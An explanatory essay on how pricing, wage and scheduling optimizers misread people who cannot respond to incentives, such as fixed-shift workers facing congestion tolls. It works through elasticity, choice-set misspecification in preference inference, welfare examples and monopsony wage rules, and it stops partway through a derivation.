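# When AI Systems Set Incentives for People Who Cannot Change Their Behavior

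## What goes wrong when an incentive meets someone who cannot respond?

Software now sets many prices, pay rates, shifts and work targets. A toll road may change its price every few minutes to keep traffic moving, a delivery platform may offer a different fee for each job, and a shop may base its rota on a forecast of customers. Each system relies on a model of how people react, sometimes a very crude one. The model might predict that a higher toll will lead some drivers to travel later, or that a higher fee will lead more couriers to accept a job. Some people cannot react as the model predicts because of circumstances in their lives that the system has no data on.

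In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse starts her shift at seven in the morning. No bus or train gets her to the hospital by then, so she drives, passing under a toll gantry at about half past six. To reduce peak traffic, the operator raises the toll at that hour from $4 to $8, but leaves it at $4 before half past five and after half past seven. To pay the lower toll, she would have to either leave early, which would mean finding someone to look after her children before dawn and waiting an hour in the hospital car park, or leave late and miss the start of her shift. She pays the $8. At three shifts a week and fifty weeks a year, the increase costs her $600 a year.

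The toll system recorded that her vehicle passed at 6:31 that morning and that she paid $8. Last month's entry was the same except that the toll was $4. The database has no field for her rota, the bus timetable or the children, so it shows only that she kept driving as before after the toll doubled.

At this point, nothing has necessarily gone wrong. A congestion toll can work without every driver changing their schedule. If one driver in ten shifts to another hour, the road may flow freely and the nurse gets a quicker journey, which may or may not be worth $4 to her. Her extra payment is a transfer (money that changes hands without changing what anyone does) rather than a deadweight loss (value destroyed when a price changes behavior for the worse). Errors arise when the operator or its software then uses her record to forecast traffic, set the next price or judge how much she minds paying.

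### The terms

Here, an optimizer is any system that adjusts prices, pay, schedules or targets to raise a measured objective. Some optimizers are simple rules, such as "add fifty cents whenever average speed falls below 45 miles an hour". Others are models trained on millions of past trips or shifts. Both kinds make the same error because neither has the nurse's rota among its inputs. A better statistical method fits the recorded data more closely, but the rota is still missing from that data.

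Elasticity is the percentage change in behavior that follows a one percent change in a price or wage:

elasticity = (% change in quantity) ÷ (% change in price)

Suppose 1,000 drivers use the road at the peak, and a 10% rise in the toll leads 20 of them to stop. Traffic falls by 2%, so the elasticity is −0.2. Behavior is inelastic when this number is near zero. The number is an average of the drivers' individual elasticities, weighted by how many trips each driver makes. It could come from 1,000 drivers who each respond a little, or from 800 who don't respond at all and 200 whose elasticity is −1. In the second case, no driver has an elasticity of −0.2.

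A person's choice set is the list of options she can actually take, as opposed to those in the optimizer's model. The toll model includes at least four options for the nurse (drive early, drive at the peak, drive late, take transit), but she has only one. A hidden constraint is a limit on what a person can do that the optimizer does not observe. The nurse faces several, and any one of them would rule out an option.

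Economists call people marginal if a small change in price would lead them to switch, and inframarginal if it would not. The nurse is inframarginal about when she travels. Standard models of rush hour tend to leave out people like her. In these models the queue adjusts until no traveler strictly prefers their own departure time to all the others, so everyone is marginal. Hall (2024), in *Inframarginal Travelers and Transportation Policy*, added inframarginal travelers and found that the models then fit the data much better. The best congestion toll typically changed by at least 25%, so the omission matters even to someone who cares only about setting the right toll. The effects on who gains and who loses also became significantly worse.

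### "Cannot", "will not" and "can, at a ruinous cost"

In a simple model, a person switches when the saving is worth more to them than the trouble of switching. Moving out of the peak saves $4. A hospital accountant who may start work whenever he likes still drives at half past six, because he would rather pay $4 than rearrange his morning. He would probably switch if the saving were $12. A wheelchair user whose station has no lift cannot take the train instead, whatever the fare.

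The nurse is in neither position. She could pay a sitter to come at five, take a taxi, turn up late until her manager disciplines her, or resign, but each of these would leave her much worse off than paying the toll.

Most real cases are probably like hers, though this is an inference from how constraints work, not a survey result. Very few limits on adult life are physically impossible to get around, since people can leave jobs, hire sitters and take taxis. They are usually held back by the size of the penalty, which is steep for low-paid workers. Stepick (2022), in *Shifting Hours*, a research brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes workers who risk penalties, which can include losing their jobs, if they refuse mandatory overtime. Stepick also cites research on managers who punish people for declining hours by giving them worse schedules later. According to *Collateral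 Damage* (2025), a report by the National Women's Law Center, a US advocacy group, many people in low-paid jobs cannot make even minor changes to their schedules without suffering for it.

Whether a cost is ruinous also depends on the person's means. A $40 taxi ride is an annoyance to a surgeon but takes a large part of a hospital cleaner's pay for the day.

The distinction matters because the three groups respond alike to low tolls but differently to high ones. At the tolls an operator normally charges, the accountant, the wheelchair user and the nurse all keep driving at the peak, and the next section explains why data on behavior cannot tell them apart. If the toll rises high enough, the accountant stops driving at the peak with little hardship, while the wheelchair user continues as before. The nurse eventually stops too, but she does so by leaving her job. A traffic count records her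 departure and the accountant's in the same way, as one fewer car at the peak.

### Where the constraints come from

Six kinds of constraint account for most of the cases in road pricing and low-paid work.

| Constraint | What it rules out | What could loosen it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start time | Traveling outside the peak | A shift swap, in weeks; a new rota or employer, in months |
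| Care duties | Work or travel that overlaps with a school run or a relative's needs | Paid care, in weeks if a place exists and the money does; children growing up, in years |
| Second job | Shifts that overlap with the other employer's | Enough hours or pay in one job, in months |
| No transport | Any hour without a bus or a lift | A car or a shared ride, in weeks or months; a new route or a house move, in years |
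| Debt | Turning down work, or taking unpaid time to find better work | Repayment or new terms, in months or years |
| Bodily limits | Faster, longer or less rested work | Recovery or treatment, in weeks or months; for some conditions, nothing |

The time scales are rough guesses. Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, may provide better evidence. More than 11,000 people answered in both years of Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), so researchers can track how each person's job and circumstances change.

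Some of these limits make others worse. According to the National Women's Law Center, many child care centers charge by the week or month regardless of how often the child attends. A parent who does not know next week's shifts therefore often cannot afford to keep a place. She then relies on relatives and can work only when they are available. Someone who gets a lift to work from a friend has to fit the friend's schedule. A part-time worker may need a second job to pay the rent while her first employer requires "open availability", meaning that she must be free to work at any time.

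Unlike the other constraints, debt can reverse a person's response to an incentive. A courier with a car payment due on Friday may work more hours after a pay cut because the payment stays the same, whereas the usual assumption is that people work less when pay falls.

Constraints can also come and go. Rob, a maintenance worker interviewed for Gallup's *Work Schedules Fail Millions of U.S. Employees*, has his three grandsons living with him half of the time. During the school year he leaves early to meet them after school and makes up the hours by working longer on Fridays. The school's closing time is as rigid as the nurse's shift, but he copes because his employer knows about it and lets him arrange his work around it. A system given only his average hours could not detect the constraint.

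Given time, many people can adjust, so most behavior is more elastic in the long run than in the short run. The nurse might change wards or find a colleague to ride with. But people make such changes when they expect the new price to last, and a toll that changes every few minutes gives them little to plan around. Some people who adjust over time still end up taking the ruinous option. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* reports that in 2025, 7% of Americans aged 25 to 54 were out of work and gave health limits or disability as a reason. Childcare was a reason for 6% of women in that age group and 2% of men. No employer's scheduling data will show the constraints that kept these people from working.

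### How many workers lack control of their hours

The best recent figure for the United States comes from Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025), a survey of 18,429 people who had worked for pay in the previous week. It found that 41% of employees have little or no control over their work schedules. Gallup counts employees as having control only if they have a say in at least two of three things: how many hours they work, which days they work, and when they take a few hours off for personal reasons. The figure leaves out independent contractors, and so most gig workers. In the same survey, 71% of employees said they are free to decide how they do their tasks, so that freedom evidently does not bring control over schedules.

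Older official data show how unevenly that freedom is spread. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Flexibilities and Work Schedules* (2019), 57% of wage and salary workers in 2017–18 could vary when they started and stopped work. Only about a third of them, or roughly 20% of all workers, could do so frequently, which limits how many could regularly avoid a peak toll. In education and health services, the nurse's sector, 45% had any such flexibility. Among full-time workers, 45% of the lowest-paid quarter had it, compared with 70% of the highest-paid quarter. The gap was wider in relative terms for those who could vary their times frequently, at about 9% and 34%.

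Parents of children under 18 had no more flexibility at work than anyone else (56% against 57%), so people with a school run do not generally end up in jobs that fit around it.

When hours do vary, the employer's needs are often the reason. The Federal Reserve found that in 2025, 16% of workers had schedules that changed with their employer's needs and 10% had schedules that changed at their own request.

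The surveys make it hard to defend a model that assumes everyone can shift by half an hour, and they suggest that such a model is most often wrong about low-paid workers. But they don't count the people who cannot respond to an incentive. A worker with no say over her hours may live next to a railway station and could take the train instead, while a consultant who sets his own hours may have to drop off a child at eight.

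### Four errors

The simplest mistake is to predict a response that does not happen. In the example of 1,000 drivers, 800 of whom never leave the peak, an operator who wants 250 fewer peak cars would calculate from an elasticity of −0.2 that the toll must rise 125%, from $4 to $9. If the 200 flexible drivers keep responding at the same rate, they will all have left by the time the toll reaches $8. Raising it to $9 removes no more cars, so the road still carries 800 instead of the forecast 750. A rule that raises the toll until the count falls to 750 would keep raising it indefinitely.

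Another error is to mistake a lack of response for strong desire or willing consent. Economists infer a person's willingness to pay from what she does pay. The nurse paid double without changing her habits, so an analyst could conclude that she places a high value on a fast trip at half past six, when she is actually paying to keep her job. The same error occurs with wages, since a courier who accepts a low fee because the rent is due leaves the same record as one who thinks the fee is fair.

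An optimizer can also learn from the few people who can move and treat them as typical. When a toll changes, nearly all the information about the burden of switching comes from the drivers who switch. If 20 people moved their trips by half an hour to save $4, then the change was a burden of less than $4 for each of those 20. An optimizer that applies this estimate to everyone will put the nurse's burden at under $4 too, when avoiding the toll would mean finding a sitter before dawn or losing her job. The rush-hour models that Hall criticizes have this error built in, because every traveler in them is marginal.

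In the remaining case, people do respond, but someone mistakes their compliance under pressure for spare capacity. A shop worker who needs the hours closes the store at night and opens it again the next morning, a pattern known as "clopening", which the National Women's Law Center says may leave too little time to get home and rest. The scheduling system records a filled shift, which makes her look available for the same pattern next week. In a warehouse, a picker skips a break to reach the hourly target, and a manager who sees in the data that the target was met may raise it. Economists call it the ratchet effect when meeting a target becomes the reason for a higher one. These workers managed the extra work by losing sleep or missing a break, which they can keep up only for so long.

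## Why can a system that learns from behavior not tell "cannot" from "will not"?

To infer what someone wants from what she did, a system has to assume what else she could have done. If a commuter pays $9 to travel at eight when she could have traveled at ten for $2, her choice is evidence that she prefers the earlier trip. If she could not have traveled at ten, the payment is not evidence of that preference. Toll records seldom show whether she had the other option, just as pay records seldom show whether the nurse had one.

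### One trip, two conclusions

Many systems that learn from behavior use some version of the Boltzmann choice model, which economists know as the logit model. It assumes that people usually pick their best option, sometimes pick a worse one, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

probability of choosing an option = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over every option in the assumed choice set

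The value of an option is what it is worth to the person minus its price. Her choice sensitivity is β. When β is zero, she picks at random, and when it is high, she almost always picks the best option. When β is one per dollar, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as one that is a dollar worse. The denominator sums over the options the system assumes she has, so a wrong choice set enters the calculation there.

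A commuter travels at 8:00 for $9 although traveling at 10:00 costs $2. The system starts with two equally likely hypotheses: traveling at 8:00 is worth $10 more to her than traveling at 10:00, or it is worth $2 more. The early trip costs $7 extra, so it leaves her $3 better off under the first hypothesis and $5 worse off under the second.

| | 8:00 is worth $10 more | 8:00 is worth $2 more |
|---|---|---|
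| Chance that she travels at 8:00, if she could also go at 10:00 | 95.3% | 0.7% |
| Chance that she travels at 8:00, if it is her only option | 100% | 100% |
| Belief after one trip, assuming that she could go at 10:00 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Belief after one trip, knowing that she could not | 50% | 50% |

The beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how likely it made the observation. If she could have traveled at either time, her trip was 142 times as likely under the $10 hypothesis as under the $2 hypothesis, so a single trip raises the system's belief in the $10 hypothesis from 50% to 99.3%. If 8:00 was her only option, the trip was certain under both hypotheses, so the belief should stay at 50%.

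More data of the same kind makes the mistake worse. After a second identical trip, the system assigns the $10 hypothesis a probability of 99.995%, but the correct probability stays at 50% no matter how many mornings she drives.

A careful designer could include the hypothesis that she has no alternative. If that hypothesis has a 10% prior, the probability of the $10 hypothesis after one trip is 90% instead of 99.3%. But suppose the designer also adds the hypothesis that 8:00 is worth $30 more to her. Someone with that preference would choose 10:00 about once in ten billion mornings, and someone who cannot travel at 10:00 would never choose it, so the two hypotheses predict the same record. If the system starts by assigning them equal probabilities, it will still do so after a thousand trips.

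Much of what the system appears to learn about the strength of a preference also comes from the formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's losses from bad choices become negligible on average over time, the observer can infer the learner's preferred action in each situation but generally nothing about how the other actions rank. Assuming Boltzmann choice restores guarantees about the full set of preferences. The paper describes this as a strong assumption about people, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option.

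### When the assumed options are wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the error in simulated robots that learn a person's goals by watching her. The paper introduces it with the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because she never noticed a larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

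In their experiments, a simulated person crosses a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some containing lava, toward a goal in the far corner. Reaching the goal is worth 2 points. The robot does not know how many points she gains or loses by touching lava or by taking another step. She demonstrates the best route in her choice set, and the robot applies the Boltzmann formula twice, once with her real choice set and once with a wrong one. It then plans a route from each result. Regret is the number of points the robot loses, by her true scoring, when it uses the wrong set. It can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes happens to bring the robot's estimate closer to her true scoring.

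The researchers distinguished five classes of error and ran 24 trials of each. The commuting examples in this table are invented.

| Error in the assumed choice set | Could the person take the best option? | Commuting example | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits real options | Yes | The system leaves out a bus that the driver would not take anyway | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacks | Yes | The system lists a 10:00 trip that she cannot make and would not want | −0.04 |
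| Does both | Yes | The system makes both of these mistakes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacks | No | The system lists a 10:00 trip that she would take if she could | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | The system lists that 10:00 trip and leaves out a worse option that she has, such as sleeping at work | 2.059 |

They left out cases in which the person chooses something missing from the robot's list, because that choice immediately reveals the mistake. Nobody ever takes an option that exists only on the list, so it looks like one that people dislike and the mistake goes unnoticed.

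Median regret was zero in every class, so in a typical trial the robot did as well with the wrong list as with the right one. A robot can misjudge how much someone dislikes lava and still take the same route. A toll operator can likewise be quite wrong about the nurse and still set a sensible toll.

The averages differ because of a few very bad trials. In the worst class, the largest regret was 24.7 points, about twelve times the value of reaching the goal, and that one trial made up about half of the class's total regret. These failures happen when all the routes open to the person are poor and she picks the least bad one. If every other route on the robot's list is better than hers, the robot concludes that she wanted long walks and lava, when she was trying to avoid them.

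Freedman and colleagues point out that listing all her real options gives some protection, because the list includes the even worse routes she rejected. Their argument applies only if she has at least two options. The nurse has one, so she rejected nothing and the list does not protect her. If she hates mornings and would rather travel at ten even at the same price, a system that lists both times will still infer that she likes to travel early.

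A further test, on a fifth grid, replaced random choice sets with a plausible human habit. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, because she takes "goal" to mean the place where a route must end. The robot's list includes one more route, which avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. Her best available route is long and crosses lava, so the robot wrongly assumes that she considered the lava-free route and rejected it. This one extra route leads to a regret of 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

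They also proved that the errors cancel on average under two conditions. The first, symmetry, is that the person is as likely to have the set of options X while the robot assumes Y as to have Y while the robot assumes X. The second is that she would make the same choice from either set. Swapping the two sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so expected regret is zero.

Neither condition fits a toll road. An operator that lists the same four ways to travel for every driver will mostly err in one direction, by assuming people have options they lack. The second condition fails for exactly the people whose constraints matter, such as the nurse, who would choose differently if she could. For the same reason, the paper's advice to assume too many options rather than too few works badly here. It helps when the person's best option is usually open to her, but the system that reached 99.3%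 about the commuter had assumed one option too many.

A toy setting like this can show that a mechanism exists and what triggers it, but not how often the worst case occurs on a real road or what it costs in dollars. The researchers acknowledge that drawing most of the choice sets at random is unrealistic, and real constraints such as shift patterns and school hours are not random.

### Insurance and working hours

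Economists have written about unobserved choice sets since the 1970s and have found signs of them in ordinary data. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) describe two extremes: someone who can choose from the full list of options reveals that she prefers her choice to everything else on it, while someone with only one option reveals nothing about her preferences. Most applied researchers assume that people can choose from the full list.

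They tested that assumption on 111,890 American households buying collision insurance for a car. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a repair bill it would pay itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. The insurer's prices made the $200 deductible a bad choice for almost everyone. Moving from $200 to $250 cut the premium by as much as moving from $100 to $200, but added only half as much risk. Anyone who found the first $100 increase worthwhile should therefore have gone on to $250. Yet 15.2% of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined.

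The researchers concluded that at least 76% of households must have chosen from a shortened list of deductibles. An agent may have quoted only some of them, or a household may have ruled out $1,000 because it could not come up with that much cash after a crash. The 76% figure depends on the researchers' model of how people weigh risks. It doesn't measure hardship, because it counts households that never looked at an option along with those that could not afford it.

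The shortened lists change what the data imply about preferences. A household that picks a low deductible because it has no savings looks like one that is afraid of risk. One measure of that fear is how much a household would pay, beyond the average loss, to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. Cohen and Einav, who studied Israeli drivers and assumed that everyone chose from the full list, estimated $267. Barseghyan and colleagues, who allowed for shorter lists, found that their American data fit any average from $62 to $307.

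Even this wide range required assuming that every household had at least three of the five options. If an unknown share of people may have had only one, the data place no limits on preferences. An upper limit on that share makes the data somewhat informative again, but that limit has to come from another source. On a toll road, the relevant share would be the drivers who cannot travel at another time.

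The same error arises with working hours, where the constraint is "cannot work more" rather than "cannot travel later". In *Labour supply and taxation with restricted choices*, Beffy, Blundell and colleagues (2014) studied 11,458 British mothers between 1997 and 2002. Under the tax and benefit system, some ranges of hours brought in no more money than a shorter week, so no one free to set her hours would choose them. They found that 7.5% of the women worked such hours.

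They then estimated a model in which each woman chooses between not working and two offers of hours from employers, which may be identical. It matched the actual pattern of hours much better than the standard model, and it implied that the women were more responsive to pay than they had appeared. In a simulation without restrictions on hours, 77.8% of the women took a job, compared with about 60% who actually had one. The simulated figure depends on the assumption of two independent offers. Still, an analyst who ignored the restrictions would have attributed much of the gap to a preference for staying at home.

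Constrained people often differ from everyone else in other ways, which makes it harder to tell "cannot" from "will not." *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for data that cannot fully answer a question, notes that a hidden factor, such as a shortage of cash, may affect both what people can choose and what they prefer. Low-paid workers, who tend to have less say over their hours, probably also care more about each dollar.

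### What a price experiment can settle

Changing the price and seeing who responds can distinguish "cannot" from "will not" only if the operator chooses at random where to change it. Frydrych (2026), in *Worker Utility as Hysteresis*, analyzed 36,891 offers of short shifts in shops, hospitality, warehouses and healthcare on a Polish gig platform. Workers accepted 84.4% of all offers, but only 62.4% of those that paid 8% to 22% more than the client's usual rate, compared with 87.1% in the baseline group.

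High-paying shifts had low acceptance because the platform's operators sometimes raised the pay on shifts that workers had already refused, not because better pay put people off. This mixes the effect of pay with the difficulty of the work, and Frydrych says that only a randomized experiment could separate them. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same data as a controlled experiment that varied pay for randomly selected clients. The two descriptions conflict, and the low acceptance at high pay fits the operators' practice of raising pay on refused shifts much better than it fits random assignment.

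The model still recommends pay cuts for 74.2% of shifts, with a median cut of 31%, and small raises for most of the rest. It predicts that these changes would reduce the wage bill by 21.3% and increase the share of filled shifts by 9.7 percentage points. These results are simulated, and they depend on workers' response to pay, which the data could not isolate. For 88% of the proposed cuts, the legal minimum wage stopped the model from going lower. The paper treats a high chance of acceptance as a buffer that the platform can turn into savings, whatever the worker's reason for accepting.

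Random prices would fix the first problem. Suppose a hospital town and a university town each have 1,000 drivers at the peak, and both operators vary the peak surcharge at random between $0 and $10. In both towns, every extra dollar removes 30 cars, leaving 700 at $10. Both operators now have the same sound estimate of elasticity within that range, and either can use it to predict tomorrow's traffic.

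In the hospital town, the 700 who remain have fixed shifts, while in the university town they could travel later but gain more than $10 from an early start. If both employers let their staff start at ten, the hospital town's roads would clear and the university town's would stay full. A lecturer who pays the $10 surcharge shows that the early trip is worth at least that much more to her than a later one, but a nurse who pays it shows only that she would rather pay than lose her job. Hall's finding that rush-hour models fit better with inframarginal travelers is likewise evidence that such people exist, but it doesn't show why they don't change their travel times.

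A wider range of prices does not solve this. Economists say that data identify preferences when only one set of preferences fits the data. In *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, Agarwal and Somaini (2025) proved that if some people have hidden limits on their choices and nothing in the data shifts those limits, variation in what makes an option attractive cannot identify preferences, even if it covers every possible value. For any combination of preferences and choice sets, their proof constructs another that produces the same choices at every price. Real toll experiments cover a range of only a few dollars, so even more combinations fit.

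### What would tell the two apart

Agarwal and Somaini show that preferences and choice sets can be identified once the data also contain something that changes what people can choose without changing what they want. Their example is kidney dialysis in California, where a clinic with no free places may turn a new patient away. Distance from home affects which clinic a patient wants, and an unusually high caseload affects whether the clinic accepts her. Using both, they estimated that patients had a 59.1% chance of being accepted at their first-choice clinic. If they had ignored the refusals, they would have concluded that the largest clinics were the most popular, when those clinics merely had more room.

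For the nurse, the equivalent would be a change in her rota. If the hospital moves one ward's start from seven to nine and the nurses on that ward stop driving at half past six, they were driving then because of the shift. The comparison assumes that the new rota did not also change how they feel about early mornings, and that the hospital did not choose the ward because its staff wanted to start later.

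A person's past behavior can help if it has varied. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria) describes methods that build a "sufficient set" from a person's earlier choices. A driver who has traveled at both eight and ten this month could evidently do either, and if her circumstances have not changed, an analyst can compare those two times without guessing which others were open to her. The nurse's toll record contains a single departure time, so the analyst has nothing to compare.

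Machine learning researchers have proposed a similar remedy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues that learning goals from behavior alone is brittle when the assumed model of behavior is wrong, and proposes training on cases where the goals are already known. A toll operator would need to learn some drivers' preferences and limits in another way, most simply by asking them questions such as what time they have to be at work. Economists already collect this kind of information for less important decisions. Barseghyan and colleagues cite studies that used stock counts from vending machines and surveys of which coffee brands shoppers had heard of.

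## How much is lost when the assumed elasticity is wrong, and who loses it?

Charging people who have no alternative is not wasteful in itself, although that is a common complaint, because the nurse's extra $4 is only a transfer to the toll operator. Economists have long known this about taxes. Stiglitz (2015), in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, notes that a tax on something in fixed supply, such as land, causes no distortion.

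This result follows from the usual way of measuring welfare. *Optimal Urban Transportation Policy* (Almagro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2024), a study of Chicago, measures welfare as travelers' gains from their trips after paying for them, plus government revenue and private operators' earnings, minus environmental harm. A toll counts as both a loss to the driver and revenue, so the two cancel out. If the nurse keeps driving, total welfare is the same whether she pays $8 or $80.

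A driver who cannot change her trip pays the higher toll, and if too few other drivers respond to it, she doesn't get the faster journey that was supposed to make up for it. An operator disappointed by the response may then raise the toll again.

### One hundred trips

In a hypothetical example, a road carries 100 trips at the peak, and each trip costs other people $6 in delay or pollution. The planner assumes that each $1 of toll will remove 4 trips and sets a $5 toll to remove 20.

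Removing 20 trips saves other people $120, but the 20 drivers lose the value of their trips. The first driver to give up a trip barely cared about it, and the last would have paid almost $5 to keep it, so the average loss is $2.50 and the total is $50. The planner expects a net gain of $70.

But 60 of the drivers cannot move. The other 40 respond just as the planner assumed everyone would, so each $1 removes only 1.6 trips and the $5 toll removes 8. Other people save $48 and those 8 drivers lose $20 in total, so the net gain is $28, or 40% of what the planner expected.

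If the planner insists on removing 20 trips, they have to raise the toll to $12.50. The drivers who leave lose $6.25 each on average, or $125 in total, while other people save $120.

| | Toll | Trips removed | Saved for others | Value of lost trips | Net gain | Paid by the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's forecast | $5 | 20 | $120 | $50 | $70 | – |
| Same toll, true response | $5 | 8 | $48 | $20 | $28 | $300 |
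| Toll raised to hit the target | $12.50 | 20 | $120 | $125 | −$5 | $750 |
| Toll equal to the harm | $6 | 9.6 | $57.60 | $28.80 | $28.80 | $360 |

The operator would not see a problem in its accounts, because 92 drivers pay a total of $460 when the forecast was for 80 drivers to pay $400. By contrast, London's congestion charge raised less than expected because people shifted to public transit, according to Almagro and colleagues. If a toll raises more than forecast, drivers may be less flexible than the planner thought, although growing traffic would also increase revenue.

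Suppose that all the harm is delay and that the remaining drivers share the time savings equally. With the $5 toll, one of the 60 was forecast to save $1.50 worth of time, but she saves only 52 cents' worth. A $12.50 toll does save her the $1.50, but she pays two and a half times as much. If the operator also divides all the toll money equally among the original 100 drivers, she comes out 12 cents ahead with the $5 toll and a dollar behind with the $12.50 toll. The refund no longer covers her loss at the higher toll because the 20 people who stopped driving also get a share.

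The example assumes that the 60 pay whatever the toll is, but some, like the nurse, would eventually quit. Standard welfare accounting caps her loss at the $12.50 a shift she would have paid in tolls, because she would have stayed if the job's advantage over her next best option were worth more than that to her. That reasoning assumes she can find the money. Someone who runs out of cash a week before payday can lose a job worth far more to her than the toll.

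### Tolls set at the harm, and volume targets

In the example, no toll does better than $6, the amount of harm that each trip causes. If each $1 removes *b* trips, each trip causes harm *h* and the toll is *t*, then

net gain = *b* × *t* × (*h* − *t*/2)

The toll removes *b* × *t* trips. Each one removed saves other people *h* and costs the driver who gives it up *t*/2 on average, so the net gain is *b* × *t* × (*h* − *t*/2). The responsiveness *b* affects the size of the gain but not the best toll, which is always *t* = *h*. A planner who charged $6 while overestimating *b* would expect a gain of $72 and get $28.80, but $6 would still be the best toll.

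A volume target has no such protection. Removing *Q* trips requires a toll of *Q*/*b*, and the net gain is *Q* × *h* − *Q*²/(2*b*). Because *b* is in the denominator, the losses grow as the number of flexible drivers shrinks. If only 25 of the 100 drivers could move, removing 20 trips would require a $20 toll and leave society $80 worse off. If only 15 could move, no toll would remove 20 trips as long as the rest kept paying. Software that raises a toll until traffic falls to a set level has a volume target, even though drivers experience it as a price.

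Charging for harm is safe from errors about elasticity only when the alternatives are properly priced. Almagro and colleagues show that the best toll also depends on what people do instead of paying it. If they move to another road that is congested and free, the toll should be lower, and working out how much lower requires knowing how many will switch.

The constant $6 also matters. On a real road, an extra car does little harm when traffic is light and a lot when the road is nearly full. For such cases, Weitzman (1974) showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* that a planner who is unsure about costs should set a quantity if the benefit of each further unit falls faster than its cost rises, and a price if it falls more slowly. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where it would be reckless to offer a price per flight and hope for the right number.

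The toll example can be adapted to show both outcomes. With 40 flexible drivers, each trip removed is worth about 63 cents more to its driver than the one before. On a quiet road, suppose the first trip removed saves other people $10 and each further one saves 25 cents less. On a road close to gridlock, suppose the first saves $45 and each further one saves $2 less. The twentieth trip saves $5 on either road, so a planner with the wrong elasticity would choose a $5 toll or a target of 20 trips removed for both. On the quiet road, the toll produces a net gain of $52 and the target $25. On the road near gridlock, the toll produces $276 and the target $375. A planner trying to prevent gridlock therefore has a good reason to set a target for traffic volume, but the 60 inflexible drivers still pay a total of $750 under it.

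An operator may be able to avoid the choice by charging for the harm at whatever level of traffic it observes and recalculating as traffic changes. If the adjustments are small enough, the toll settles at the best level ($7.14 on the quiet road and $10.71 on the other) without anyone estimating an elasticity. Weitzman similarly argues that if planners could adjust continually and everyone responded at once, it would not matter which instrument they used. Toll software can adjust almost continually, but drivers with jobs are far from able to respond at once.

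Some of the theory is more favorable to quantity targets. Weitzman adds in a footnote that greater uncertainty about how strongly people respond strengthens the case for them. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, finds that emissions permits can beat carbon taxes when planners know too little to put probabilities on the slopes of costs and damages. I don't think either result justifies the target in the example, because both are about planners who know they are unsure and choose a quantity accordingly. This planner is confident that removing the twentieth trip costs its driver $5, when it costs $12.50. A planner who suspected that most drivers were stuck would have chosen a smaller target.

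### When the optimizer keeps the money

For a company that keeps the toll, the transfer is the purpose of the price. The Lerner rule gives the price that maximizes its profit:

(price − cost of one more unit) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

I omit the minus sign from elasticities here. In a University of Puget Sound economics textbook's example, the elasticity is 10 and the most profitable price is about 11% above cost. At an elasticity of 2 the price is double the cost, and at 1.25 it is five times the cost. At 1 or below the pricing rule has no solution, because every increase raises profit. The company keeps raising the price until customers start to leave or a rival or regulator stops it.

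Suppose a company owns the road with 100 trips, has no costs per trip, and makes the same mistake as the planner. It calculates that a toll of $12.50 would be most profitable, with 50 drivers paying a total of $625. When it charges that toll, 80 drivers stay and pay a total of $1,000. If the company learns from this result, it will raise the toll. At $25, the last flexible driver leaves and the other 60 pay a total of $1,500. Each further dollar on the toll brings in another $60. The company's overestimate of elasticity had kept the toll lower for the drivers who could not leave, so they pay more once it measures elasticity better.

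The same logic applies to wages. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2025), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, give the rule for an employer that has some power over pay:

wage = value of an hour's work × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)

The elasticity here is the percentage increase in the employer's workforce when it pays 1% more. If an hour's work is worth $30, the employer pays $24 at an elasticity of 4 and $15 at an elasticity of 1. An employer that assumes an elasticity of 4 when it is actually 1 therefore pays $9 an hour more than it needs to, and its workers lose that $9 if the employer discovers its mistake.

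In their research review *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, Azar and Marinescu (2024) report that most estimates of this elasticity fall between 2 and 6, which would put the $30 worker's pay between $20 and about $25.70. They find that the markdown, measured as a share of the wage, typically ranges from 15% to 50%. Wages would rise by that percentage if employers lost this power and nothing else changed.

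NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* explains that economists often estimate the elasticity from how many workers quit when pay is lower. Quit rates, like toll records, don't distinguish people who cannot change their behavior from those who choose not to. In one family of models that Azar and Marinescu describe, employers have power because workers have different preferences over jobs. A father who stays in the only job that ends before school does would appear in such a model as someone who particularly likes that job, and his employer can pay him less whether he likes it or has no alternative.

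These models usually assume that an employer pays everyone the same wage, so cutting the father's pay would mean cutting his colleagues' pay too and losing those who are free to leave. The risk of losing them keeps his wage higher. If software makes a separate offer to each worker, the employer can cut his pay alone.

### Why small errors last

Near the most profitable wage, a small mistake costs the employer very little. Suppose the employer with an elasticity of 1 has 100 workers at its most profitable wage of $15. If it pays $14.25 instead, 5 of them leave and its profit falls by $3.75 an hour, from $1,500 to $1,496.25. The workers together lose about $73 an hour, roughly twenty times as much. If it pays $15.75, the workers gain about $77 an hour and its profit again falls by $3.75, so in both cases the employer has little to gain from finding its mistake.

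Dube and colleagues derive the general version:

share of profit lost ≈ ½ × elasticity × (1 + elasticity) × (percentage error in the wage)²

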